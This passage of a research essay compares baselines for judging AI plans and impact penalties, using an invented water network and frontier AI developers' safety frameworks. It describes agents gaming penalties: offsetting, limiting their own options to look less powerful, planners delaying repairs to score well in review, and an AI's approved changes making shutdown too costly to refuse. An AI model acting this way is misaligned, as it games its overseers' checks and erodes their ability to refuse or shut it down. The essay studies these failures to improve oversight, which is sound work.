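With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for a delayed effect when it sets the effect in motion, but it still has no reason to prevent the effect afterwards. In the earlier red-light example, the agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. That penalty is the same whether or not the agent later brakes, and braking would probably add a further penalty.

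Vika describes this as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. The stepwise baseline treats everything the agent has already done as given, which removes the reason to put the vase back on the belt. It also removes the reason to brake, because braking undoes something the agent has done too. Vika prefers to return to the never-deployed baseline and rely on the task reward to protect the wanted effects, but this proposal has the drawbacks that Lindner and colleagues found.

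The trade-off is different when a person approves plans. A penalty discourages any departure from the default, whereas a reviewer can see that a living pedestrian is better than a dead one and approve the braking. The reviewer is more likely to make the opposite mistake of giving the AI too much credit. Suppose the 12th change to the water network will cause a main to burst at step 20. A review with rollouts shows this at step 12, and the reviewers accept it because a repair seems easy. At step 19, the plan to repair the main prevents a burst that would otherwise happen, so it looks like one of the best plans they have seen. Selecting planners by how well their plans do in review will therefore favor those that leave repairs until they are urgent.

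### An agent that restricts its own choices

Stuart Armstrong found a different flaw in 2020, using an example in which a robot receives a reward for reaching a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is for reaching a red button, so the robot receives a penalty whenever a move changes how soon it could get there. It starts seven squares from the red button. The short route to the blue button takes 8 steps and brings the robot within three squares of the red one. The long route takes 46 steps and stays at least seven squares away from the red one.

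Now suppose that the robot can block itself from moving south for a certain number of turns, and that the last move onto the red button is a move south. The robot incurs one penalty for the block, because the block delays the red reward. After that, it can't reach the red button until the block ends, whether it walks or stands still. Its steps no longer change what it could attain, so it takes the short route without further penalty. The robot was not heading for the red button anyway, so the block changes only what it could have done, which is what the penalty measures. Armstrong calls such an agent time-inconsistent, because it would accept a penalty to limit the choices of its future self.

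In a comment on Vika's post, Armstrong presented this as a problem with the stepwise penalty, but the example also applies to the never-deployed and starting-state baselines. Those baselines compare the real robot with one that stays seven squares from the red button, so the real robot gains by making sure that it can't reach the button in fewer than seven turns either. All three baselines therefore have this problem when the penalty measures what the agent could attain.

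Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, shows that the inconsistency comes from calculating the penalty by optimising over the agent's own possible actions, not from resetting the baseline at every step. If the penalty depends only on the states and not on what the agent could do in them, it is an ordinary reward, and the agent has no incentive to limit its later choices. He cautions that one could also describe the same block as a feature of the world, by saying that the robot is in a state where going south has no effect. The robot would then count as consistent but would still walk into that state to reduce its penalty.

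If a controller gave up access to a set of valves for six months, it would look less powerful on a measure of attainable utility, and its other plans would look safer, even if it had never intended to use those valves. The number of people who can run a pumping station by hand wouldn't change. This is a reason for reviewers to count staff, outages or illnesses rather than measure the AI's abilities.

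### When doing nothing is unsafe

All of these comparisons treat inaction as harmless. Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that doing nothing is often unsafe when the task requires continuous control, as with the self-driving car in the bend described earlier. The never-deployed baseline can have the same defect, for example if the agent took over from a human driver when the car was already moving. But the problem is worse for the stepwise baseline, which compares the agent's action at every step with stopping mid-task.

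An unsafe baseline also hides smaller harms. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if doing nothing would crash the car, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

The obvious remedy is to compare each action with a sensible default policy instead of with doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the default for a car, but find it hard to define such a policy independently of the task. Turner suggested training a simpler policy that represents what normally happens. Lindner and colleagues consider a policy that experts know to be safe, but designing one takes time and isn't always possible. They conclude that researchers have to solve this problem before anyone uses such penalties for continuous control. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Kosoy in which an agent can delegate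 to a human at every step, and the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. This baseline works as long as the human can still do the job.

### The water network after the 26th change

Suppose the invented water network needs 60 people to run it by hand. After 25 changes the pool is 60.3, so the city could still switch the AI off and keep the water running. The 26th change reduces the pool to 59.1. If doing nothing means that the AI stops, then from that point on it would cause the water supply to fail.

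At step 27, the reviewers compare another automated station with a city that has no water. The new station is clearly better, although it would take the pool down to 58.0. Almost any plan that keeps the AI working would also be better than that baseline. The reviewers can still rank two plans, because both are compared with the same failure, but they can no longer reject a plan for being worse than nothing. Their own approvals caused this, because each one made withdrawal, the baseline for the next plan, a little worse. This argument applies the papers' reasoning to a reviewer's decision, and none of the papers reports it as a finding.

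Nayebi proves that people benefit on average from an agent with his five objectives if two conditions hold. The overseer must stop any action that they expect to be worse than shutting the agent down, and shutting it down immediately must not be harmful on average. The water network meets the second condition at first but fails it after the 26th change, so the theorem no longer guarantees a benefit. The overseer can still meet the first condition, but it now permits harmful plans. If a shutdown is worth −100 and a plan is worth −90, the overseer lets the plan go ahead.

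Rollouts give only one warning. Suppose the reviewers simulate twelve further steps without the AI, with ordinary retirement continuing. At the 23rd change, the simulated pool ends at 59.2 if they approve and 60.1 if they refuse, so the report shows that this change would make a stop of that length unsurvivable. At the 24th change, the pool ends below 60 in both simulations, so the failure cancels out, like the coffee in the crashing car, and the reviewers see only the usual gap of 1.5%. Refusing the 23rd change wouldn't have helped much, because one more retirement step would have taken the simulated pool below 60.

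The reviewers could instead define doing nothing as refusing the new plan while the existing controllers keep running. This seems closer to what a refusal means in practice, and it makes it possible for them to refuse again. At step 27 they would compare a pool of 58.0 with one of 58.8, with the water running in both cases. But they would no longer learn from the comparison that the city can't do without the AI. They would have to ask separately what happens if the controllers stop, while the consequences are still acceptable.

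## The view that the comparison should be fixed at a past date

By step 27 of the water example, the reviewers' own approvals had lowered the standard for the next plan, because the city could no longer run its water supply without the AI. Later approvals can't lower a standard fixed at a past date. If the utility counted a pool of 100 on the day of deployment, the figure is still 100 at step 27. The reviewers can take that figure from a record, which anyone can check, instead of forecasting a world that never existed.

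Suppose the reviewers refuse any change that would leave the pool more than 10% below that count. The first five changes pass and leave a pool of 90.4. The sixth would take it to 88.6, so they refuse it. With the stepwise baseline, all forty changes passed. With the never-deployed baseline, the reviewers would have caught the decline one change later, and only if the utility had a good estimate of its retirement rate.

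### Changes that the AI did not cause

Even if the reviewers refuse the sixth change, the city crosses its limit at that step, because ordinary retirement takes the pool from 90.4 to 89.9. From then on, the reviewers would have to refuse every plan that doesn't rebuild skills, even one that only helps the utility find leaks. A city that had never deployed an AI would cross the same limit at step 22.

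A reviewer who mistakenly refuses a harmless plan because some engineers have retired is interfering, as in the sushi restaurant example, although the reviewer gains nothing by it.

A comparison with a past date can also miss a loss that the AI caused. If a new technical college would have raised the pool from 100 to 120 without the AI, but the AI's changes hold it at 100, a comparison with the day of deployment shows no loss.

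The reviewers could correct the old figure for changes that clearly had other causes, as economists correct old prices for inflation. If they allow for retirement at 0.5% per step, their standard at step 40 is 81.8 instead of 100. But this equals the never-deployed figure and depends on the same disputed retirement rate. Each correction makes the comparison fairer but bases it less on recorded data.

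### Dates in AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers already use fixed dates when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Since 2023, more than a dozen have published safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need. These frameworks apply to whole models, whereas an approval pipeline approves single actions. They also deal largely with what people could do with a model, whereas the water reviewers are judging what a plan would do to a city. But developers also have to choose a baseline, because releases come in a long series and each one changes the world in which they assess the next.

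OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses baselines from two past dates. A model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would. It has High capability in AI self-improvement if its effect, compared with OpenAI researchers' 2024 baseline, is like giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must add safeguards when a model reaches High. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model's risk before safeguards, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong.

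The fixed dates let the thresholds apply to later models as well as the first to cross them. Compared with 2021 or 2023, every model that can replace the expert whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit crosses the threshold. If developers instead compared each new model with whatever is already available, only the first such model in the world would cross it, because later ones would add nothing.

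Fixing a date still leaves the comparison imprecise. The tools of 2021 are on record, but what a novice could have done with them is known only if somebody tested it. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the biology threshold also doesn't specify whether a model has to help 0.01% of novices or all of them. The 2024 baseline will get harder to apply with time, because a researcher hired in 2026 has no 2024 baseline at OpenAI and the people who do have one will gradually leave.

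### What exactly the date freezes

The Frontier Model Forum raises a version of the interference objection when it points out that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose a textbook published in 2025 teaches novices as much as a new model does. Compared with the tools of 2021, the model gives a lot of help and so needs safeguards, although withholding it would protect nobody. Or suppose anyone could download a dangerous protocol in 2021, but publishers have since withdrawn it. A model that supplies the protocol gives no more help than the 2021 tools did, so it passes, even though it makes the protocol available again.

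How serious this problem is depends on how much of the world the developer freezes. OpenAI freezes every tool. In its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) freezes only the AI. A model crosses that threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives an example of "otherwise": "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". Textbooks and laboratory equipment can keep improving in that world, so the help that the 2025 textbook provides is no longer attributed to the model.

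But that world, the present with about three years of AI progress removed, has never existed, so somebody has to decide whether to remove a textbook too if its author wrote it with a newer model. Anthropic's wording therefore reduces interference but loses the main advantage of a past date, which is that people can use records to settle what things were like.

### Comparing with whatever is available now

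Other developers compare a new model with what people can already get. The table shows the six approaches the Frontier Model Forum described in June 2025. The dates for OpenAI and Anthropic come from their own policies.

| Developer | What it compares a new model with | Does the comparison move? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021 for biology and chemistry; its researchers in 2024 for AI self-improvement | Not for these thresholds, but rivals' releases can change the safeguards |
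| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, for novel chemical and biological weapons | Not for this threshold, but in 2025 rivals' conduct could change the safeguards |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including open-weights models | Yes |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | Yes |
| Amazon | Other publicly available research and existing tools | Yes |
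| Google | Other widely available models, when it sets security levels | Yes |

OpenAI and Meta both look for "net new" harms, but they use different baselines. OpenAI means harms that nobody could cause without frontier AI, using only existing tools such as those of 2021. Meta's baseline includes other companies' frontier models, so a harm stops being net new once a rival's model makes it possible. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reviews the published policies and finds that developers don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they use.

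That paper separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The first label is a little misleading, because the technology of 2023 included capable language models. The main difference is that the first baseline is fixed, while the second changes as new models become available.

The Frontier Model Forum says that a static standard gives consistency and clear benchmarks, while a moving one can respond to changes in the threats. It objects that a static standard could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, that companies might be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international rules, and that threats change anyway. Only the last objection is a reason to think that the comparison itself is wrong. The other two concern how acting on the result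 would affect a company, and a developer could compare a model with a 2021 baseline and then argue openly that competition justifies releasing it.

The main objection to a moving baseline is risk creep. Marginal risk is the risk a new model adds to a stated baseline. If that baseline already includes every earlier model, many small additions can be accepted one by one while the total risk grows. The ICML paper gives the same warning and recommends that developers make clear which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The Forum adds that an irresponsible company can shift a moving baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

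A fixed date removes the second problem, since new releases can't change which tools existed in 2021. It only partly removes risk creep. A developer that compares each model with the tools of 2021 still tests one model at a time, and several models that each fall just short of the threshold may do more harm in combination. To catch that, the developer would have to compare the tools of 2021 with everything available now, including its own model.

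### Comparing with a competitor's model

The most criticised moving baseline is a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them, the six in the table, refer explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. These provisions are recent. Anthropic's original 2023 policy mentioned loosening its restrictions only for an extreme emergency, and OpenAI's first framework had no such provision. Google DeepMind introduced the idea in February 2025 and removed one such line that September, but it still allows weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

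OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore using two baselines. The date determined whether a model counted as dangerous, and a competitor's behaviour could then change how much protection it needed. OpenAI's own conditions for this adjustment require it to confirm rigorously that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It also has to judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the clause but doubts that OpenAI will stay more protective.

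The reasoning behind such clauses is that extra safeguards achieve little if a criminal can use an equally capable model elsewhere. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitive but doubt that a company could show it to be true. Companies struggle to measure their own models' capabilities, and they know less about a rival's model, whose safeguards may be confidential. Even with perfect information, dropping the extra safeguards would leave the total risk from misuse unchanged only if criminals knew about the rival's riskier model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both. The total risk from accidents, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company increases it.

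*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the concept of marginal risk altogether. Its example is a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous for research and has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. The author considers it no excuse that others are taking similar risks. Discussion of the post includes the argument that there are only three to ten leading developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. A reply disputes this by supposing three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing disaster. The combined chance is 99.2%, and it falls only to 96% if one developer stops. Each developer can then claim a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

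The result depends heavily on how dangerous each company is. With a 1% chance each, the marginal risk is 0.98 percentage points, almost all of the developer's own 1%. A competitor baseline therefore assigns a developer the least marginal risk when the other companies are most reckless. Dalrymple's do-nothing formula had a similar problem, because it ignored harm to anyone who would have been harmed anyway.

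Some courts have rejected this kind of argument. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable, because they drop the test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues also note that no aviation company could persuade a regulator to relax safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

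European transport regulation does use a moving comparison. Under a principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If regulators enforce this, the standard can stay level or rise, but not fall. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that AI developers commit to safety standards as strict as the current ecosystem's and share enough information to make this possible. Without a regulator, though, the ecosystem's standard is whatever the companies in it do, so it can fall.

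### Whether the dates survive in late 2026

Anthropic's policy still uses the 2023 date, but less firmly. The company rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The date now appears in the footnote to the weapons threshold, introduced by "e.g.", so it illustrates the comparison without quite committing the company to it. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.0 described its threshold for automated AI research in terms of the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. Version 3.4 refers instead to the pace without significant contributions from AI and does not specify a year.

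The rewrite also changed the policy's purpose. Anthropic writes in the introduction that earlier versions committed it to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other companies did, and that the risk from the whole ecosystem is what matters to society. This overstates the old commitment, since the May 2025 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of competitors from recommendations it would follow only if the industry did. Anthropic can still make changes like these even if the comparison date stays fixed.

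OpenAI kept the 2021 date in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework sorts models into risk tiers, and Tier 2 for chemical and biological weapons again compares models with the tools available in 2021. Tier 1 for those weapons covers models that offer little more than publicly available information or search engines. It gives no date, so its baseline moves as those sources change.

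The new document doesn't include the 2024 researcher baseline. Its tiers for loss of control compare models with expert humans, again without giving a year. That standard could shift like the water utility's pool of skill. If experts come to rely on AI and lose practice, a model can match them without improving.

The 2024 date remains in the older document, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach when it announced the new one. It is unclear how long the date will remain, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and linked to the announcement of the framework's April 2025 version. A model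 meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and this threshold includes no date.

No revised Preparedness Framework was known by late 2026, so the latest known text still contains both the 2021 and the 2024 baselines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release.

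## The view that approval needs limits and agreed defaults, not a no-AI world

Each comparison so far requires somebody to estimate a world or interpret a record. The fourth view is that reviewers can approve plans without comparing them to a no-AI world. Nobody can now choose the never-deployed world or return to 2021, and at step 41 of the water example, the never-deployed figure made no difference to which plan was better. On this view, reviewers should ask whether the city that a plan would produce is acceptable, and whether it is better than something else they could actually approve. Similarly, a building inspector checks that a staircase is wide enough for people to escape a fire, without asking how the street would look if nobody had built the house.

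Reviewers need limits to judge whether a result is acceptable, and they need a default, meaning what happens if they refuse, to compare it with a real alternative. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives some support to the idea that people could settle both by agreement. It proposes aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social role and are negotiated by all relevant stakeholders, instead of with anyone's preferences. Applying this to approval extends the proposal, which concerns what AI systems should aim at, but reviewers could check plans against the same standards.

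### Features that should stay near zero

The most developed proposal for limits is in davidad's 2022 draft, under the name Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). It supposes that there are features $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ of a course of events $\tau$, all of them understandable to people, such that

$$\varphi_i(\tau) \approx 0 \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{existential safety is highly probable.}$$

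It must also be feasible to keep all the features near zero using technology that science can reach. This condition involves only one course of events, whereas the do-nothing formula in his later programme thesis compares two.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, gives his example of such a feature. You can be confident that your hearing is safe if the sound pressure stays below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music or what the band would have played otherwise. Marklund and colleagues mention a definition of catastrophe with the same structure, by Cross and colleagues, in which performance is catastrophic to level $\nu$ if it is no better than $\nu$. This definition doesn't require a comparison with a second world, but somebody has to choose $\nu$.

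Reviewers who use limits still need forecasts, because they decide before the plan runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a general approach that combines a safety specification, a model of how the world behaves, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. Reviewers can later check the forecast against events, which they can't do with the never-deployed baseline. If the model predicts two outages next year and nine occur, the city will know the forecast was wrong.

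The list of limits is hard to write. According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad wants to express most of the limits as violations of *Markov blankets*. A Markov blanket is the set of variables through which the inside of something, such as a person, interacts with the outside. Limits of this kind would cover deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the blanket. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he agrees that clean water and clean air would need their own specifications. He also says that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour even though the patient has consented, and he doesn't yet see how to express consent mathematically. A commenter adds that law and custom determine some boundaries, such as property rights, and asks how much of a toxin one may feed someone before it counts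 as a violation.

Water regulators answer that last question by setting maximum concentrations, so limits are more plausible for a water network than for the whole world. The programme that davidad founded has moved in a similar direction. In its second thesis, ARIA hopes that organisations will adopt AI control in areas that demand quantitative safety assurances, such as balancing an energy grid.

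But a short list of limits can leave out the thing that matters. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* contains the objection that no finite set of prohibitions would ensure existential safety, and that an AI which obeyed one could still lead humanity into a dystopia. The water reviewers don't need to ensure existential safety, but they could easily forget to include staff in their limits. If they limit only outages and contamination, all forty changes pass, because the AI keeps the water clean and running while the staff pool falls to 44.6.

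Such omissions become more serious over time. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad is optimistic about finding limits that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution. They consider it risky to rely on a partial solution for decades. Yet davidad's draft allows the top-level policy to last for decades, and an approval pipeline may run that long even if nobody planned it. People who can still tell what is missing from the limits would need to revise them regularly.

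It is also unclear who those people should be. Kolly and Segerie ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how much weight each would get. davidad mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as possibilities.

### Whether a limit is a baseline under another name

Besides limits on bad things, davidad wants a minimum of good ones, such as everyone having access to resources sufficient for at least their "previous standard of living". One objection is that this is a fixed-date baseline, since "previous" presumably means before deployment. Somebody therefore has to know how people lived then. Like any past date, it also misses gains that people would have made without the AI. It guarantees people who were poor at deployment only the same poor standard of living, and it sets no standard for people born later.

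The objection is right about the example, although the example avoids some of the harm that fixed dates cause in a penalty. The example sets a floor, so an improvement doesn't count as a deviation and nobody has a reason to reverse one. It also requires sufficient resources rather than the same ones, so a household that used to draw water from a well doesn't need the well back if it has a tap.

The objection is weaker against limits in general. Doctors can derive a limit of 80 decibels from evidence about hearing damage, and it would be the same whatever year the concert hall opened. A city could replace "previous standard" with a number of litres per person per day. The people who agreed on the number would probably look at past consumption, but reviewers could then apply it without reconstructing the past.

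However, some items that look like limits are comparisons. Kolly and Segerie's examples include not hurting people physically and not increasing their probability of dying. The second is a comparison because an increase has to be relative to something. If doing nothing would cut off the water, almost any plan satisfies that condition, as with the stepwise baseline.

davidad himself brings a baseline back in a footnote. For an initial fixed period, while the agent builds infrastructure on a planetary scale, only the counterfactual impact of its own actions on the features would count. He attaches the footnote to the word "feasible", which suggests why he needs it. If one of the features measures deaths from violence, it is well above zero on the day of deployment, and no agent could bring it down by the evening.

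Scoring the agent's impact requires estimating what each feature would otherwise have been. The footnote doesn't specify whether "otherwise" means that the agent was never deployed or that it does nothing at this step. The difference hardly matters early on, because in the water network the two baselines give the same gap after the first change and diverge only afterwards. So davidad would use the counterfactual while it is easiest to estimate and later switch to limits that don't need it. That order seems right for a long deployment, provided the initial period is short.

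### Who caused the breach

Once the initial period ends, any feature that moves away from zero counts against the agent, no matter who moved it. davidad seems to accept the implication that the agent must also stop others from causing harm. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes a 2023 tweet in which he argues that a world where powerful AIs with alien minds may arise needs a "night watchman" that can credibly threaten force. He adds that perhaps it should only defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. Such an agent doesn't need to know which violations would have happened in its absence, because its job is to stop all of them.

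A limit on the state of the world gives an agent a reason to control everything that affects that state. For example, if a water controller's objective penalised it whenever the staff pool fell below some level, it would have a reason to stop engineers from retiring. Nobody wants a water controller to do this, and the interference arises even though the objective uses no comparison world.

Reviewers who apply the limit have no such incentive, but they still can't tell from a breach what went wrong. Suppose they require a pool of at least 60, enough to run the network by hand, and therefore refuse the 26th change. Retirement alone then reduces the pool from 60.3 to 60.0, and to 59.7 a step later, so the city breaches its limit without approving any further changes. A city that had never deployed an AI would also breach it, at step 102.

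Both cities need to train people, and their reviewers can see that from the limit alone. What they can't see is that in the first city, 25 approved changes brought the shortage forward by 75 steps. To work that out, they would need the never-deployed baseline with its disputed retirement rate. The cause matters less for deciding whether to train people than for deciding who should pay for the training, or whether to trust the next plan from the same planners. A limit is therefore a good basis for a decision but a poor basis for holding anyone responsible. (It does count the effects of all earlier approvals, which a stepwise review leaves out.)

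### A safe default fixed by contract

When several plans satisfy every limit, reviewers need something to compare them with. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proposes a different default for each action. Chen is writing about insurance. Before an AI agent does anything with outside consequences, it pays a charge for the added risk, or the system blocks the action, replaces it with the default or refers it to a person. This is much like an approval pipeline, so the reasoning needs little adaptation.

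The default is the least committing action that still serves the same intention. Instead of sending an email, the agent saves a draft. Instead of paying an invoice, it prepares the payment for somebody to approve, and instead of deleting a database table, it logs the proposed deletion. The charge for action $a$ at step $t$ is

$$c_t(a) = \rho_t\big(L^{\text{do}(a),\,\pi^+}\big) - \rho_t\big(L^{\text{do}(a^0),\,\pi^+}\big).$$

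$L$ is the eventual loss, $a^0$ is the default, and $\rho_t$ turns an uncertain loss into a single risk figure. After either action, the agent follows the same continuation policy $\pi^+$, which helps with plans that take several steps. In the earlier roadworks example, $\pi^+$ could include filling the hole.

The contract fixes the default in advance. An operator who could choose it after seeing the charge would pick a risky one, since the charge is the action's risk minus the default's. Chen also sets the charge to zero when an action reduces risk, so the agent can't use a repair to offset a dangerous action. This also weakens the agent's incentive, under the stepwise baseline, to delay repairs until they are urgent.

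The charge depends on the default, the continuation policy, the risk measure, the models of the environment and the unit within which the insurer adds up risks, so Chen doesn't claim that it is the only correct one. A formal definition of harm requires a similar choice of default. In Chen's approach, the parties to the contract choose the default, and in a city those parties would need to include the residents.

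An email agent will always be able to save a draft instead of sending a message, but a chlorine controller that only drafts the next dose leaves the water untreated. Chen concedes that an agent may have no lower-risk substitute for an action, in which case a scheme like his produces only refusals.

A contract also fixes only the default action, not its consequences. Suppose that in the first year, changing the dose automatically carries a risk of 5, while the default, logging the change for an operator, carries a risk of 1. The charge is the difference, 4. Ten years later, nobody on the night shift reads the log, so the risk of the default has risen to 20. The automatic change could now carry a risk of 15, three times as much as before, and the charge would be zero. These figures are invented, but they show that under the formula, the charge for dangerous actions can fall as people become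 less able to act on the default.

### Deferring to people who may have lost the skill

Another default is to let a person act, as in Vanessa Kosoy's baseline of an agent that always delegates. It builds on what she calls delegative reinforcement learning. MIRI (2019), the research institute she was associated with, describes an algorithm that occasionally hands an action to an outside adviser, which lets the agent learn in a world with traps, meaning mistakes it can't undo. Under Kosoy's baseline, an AI should do no worse, in expectation, than its user would alone. In her formal version, gains in some possible worlds can't make up for shortfalls in others. Marklund and colleagues consider her baseline closely related to their own.

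Nobody has to negotiate this default, because the user's own ability sets it. That is convenient at first but dangerous once the user's ability declines. Suppose the water staff could at first keep the supply running on their own for 99 days out of 100. An AI that managed only 75 would clearly fail. If ten years of automation reduced the staff's figure to 70, the same AI would pass.

As with doing nothing, the result of delegating depends on when it starts. If the AI had delegated everything from the first day, the staff would have kept their skills, and the standard would be close to the never-deployed baseline. If it starts delegating today, the standard is withdrawal of the AI with whatever staff remain. Reviewers can use a drill to test only the version that starts today.

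A city might try to preserve the old standard by training a model to predict what its first-year engineers would have done. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* examines a similar safeguard, in which an agent pursues a reward but is penalised for departing from a predictive model of someone trustworthy. The paper argues mathematically that when the model is a Bayesian predictor, this penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. An experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the problem matters in practice, although the systems of the time were too weak to show it fully. The result concerns training, so it applies to reviewers only if somebody optimises plans to resemble the model's predictions. For a reviewer who only consults the model, the simpler problem is that the first-year engineers never worked on the network as it is now.

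Keeping enough staff is the more reliable way to preserve this default. A minimum of 60 people in the staff pool does that, as long as the city trains replacements for those who retire. Without such a minimum, "a human can always take over" gradually stops being true.

### What people expected the AI to do

The last default came up in an online exchange between the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and Krakovna about what people mean by "impact". Shah used the example of driving, where a stepwise baseline compares other drivers' effect on you with a world in which they all fall into a coma at the wheel. That world is full of crashes and traffic jams, so every driver who stays awake has an enormous impact on you. Krakovna replied that the never-deployed baseline compares a driver with one who never left the garage. Shah answered that the roads would then always be empty in the baseline, so you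 would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, whereas a simulated agent has an obvious starting point.

Shah suggested comparing what people do with what others expected them to do. By this measure, normal driving has almost no impact, but a driver falling into a coma has a large one. Krakovna objected that this is also a counterfactual, since it requires modeling a world that unfolds as expected. Expectations are also hard to elicit, and a single person may hold conflicting ones. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to turn his baseline into code. He had meant it to predict what people would call impactful, and he had no strong opinion on what would work best for preventing catastrophes.

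Unlike the other defaults, this one doesn't disappear as people come to depend on the AI, which is an advantage for a reviewer. At step 27 of the water example, residents expect the network to keep running, so a plan gets no credit just for keeping the water on, though it would if the alternative were a shutdown.

But expectations adapt to decline as well. By step 27, the staff pool has fallen by 2% at every step for as long as anyone on the board can remember, so the board expects another fall of 2%. The stepwise baseline at least shows a gap of 1.5%, whereas a baseline built on current expectations shows none. The remedy is to write the expectation down before approving the first change. If the reviewers had recorded then that they expected a pool of at least 90 after ten changes, they could have seen that the actual figure of 81.7 fell short, even if it no longer surprised them.

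## What has to be decided before "no AI" describes one world

Even a good forecaster can't estimate the never-deployed pool in the water example (81.8) until somebody has decided what "without the AI" means, and the phrase leaves four things undecided.

One decision is whether "no AI" removes only the system that runs the water network, everything its maker sells, or all AI. If only that system is missing, the weather service can still use AI to forecast droughts, and the technical college can still use it to train engineers. If all AI is missing, neither can, and somebody must also decide whether the simple automatic controllers that waterworks have used for decades count as AI.

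The comparison also needs a date when the two histories diverge. The shortfall at step 40 is 45.5% if the AI is absent from the first step, but 26.2%, with a comparison pool of 60.4, if it runs for twenty steps and is absent after that. For a single system, the natural date is the day it was deployed, but AI as a whole has no single deployment date.

The cause of the AI's absence also has to be decided, because it affects what fills the gap. The council might have voted against the AI, the vendor might have gone bankrupt, the equipment might have failed, or parliament might have banned such systems. If the vendor went bankrupt, the council would buy a rival vendor's AI, but a ban would keep that out as well.

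The table works through four cases with invented figures. The actual pool at step 40 is 44.6 in all of them.

| Why the AI is missing | What fills the gap | Pool in the comparison world | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The equipment fails once | The city tries again one step later | 45.3 | 1.5% |
| The vendor goes bankrupt | Another vendor's AI with the same effects | 44.6 | 0% |
| The council votes against automation | Nothing, and the pool shrinks by 0.5% per step | 81.8 | 45.5% |
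| Parliament bans such systems and pays for training | New engineers, and the pool grows by 0.5% per step | 122.1 | 63.5% |

In every case, the city made the same forty changes and the same people lost their skills. The measured loss still ranges from zero to almost two thirds, depending only on what the reviewers compare the city with.

If the equipment failed, people would probably try again, as they would with Armstrong and Levinstein's noisy wire. In the water network, retrying one step later leads to a pool of 45.3, the same as in the stepwise baseline. So a comparison with a no-AI world that begins with a technical fault may measure only the effect of one step's delay.

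Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that other methods could stop the AI from taking later attempts into account. In effect, the designer would stipulate that people who had paid for an AI gave up after one fault. That may be acceptable in a penalty, which only has to restrain an agent. A reviewer who wants to know how the AI changed a city needs a better reason to compare the city with one where people behave so oddly.

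### The nearest world without the AI

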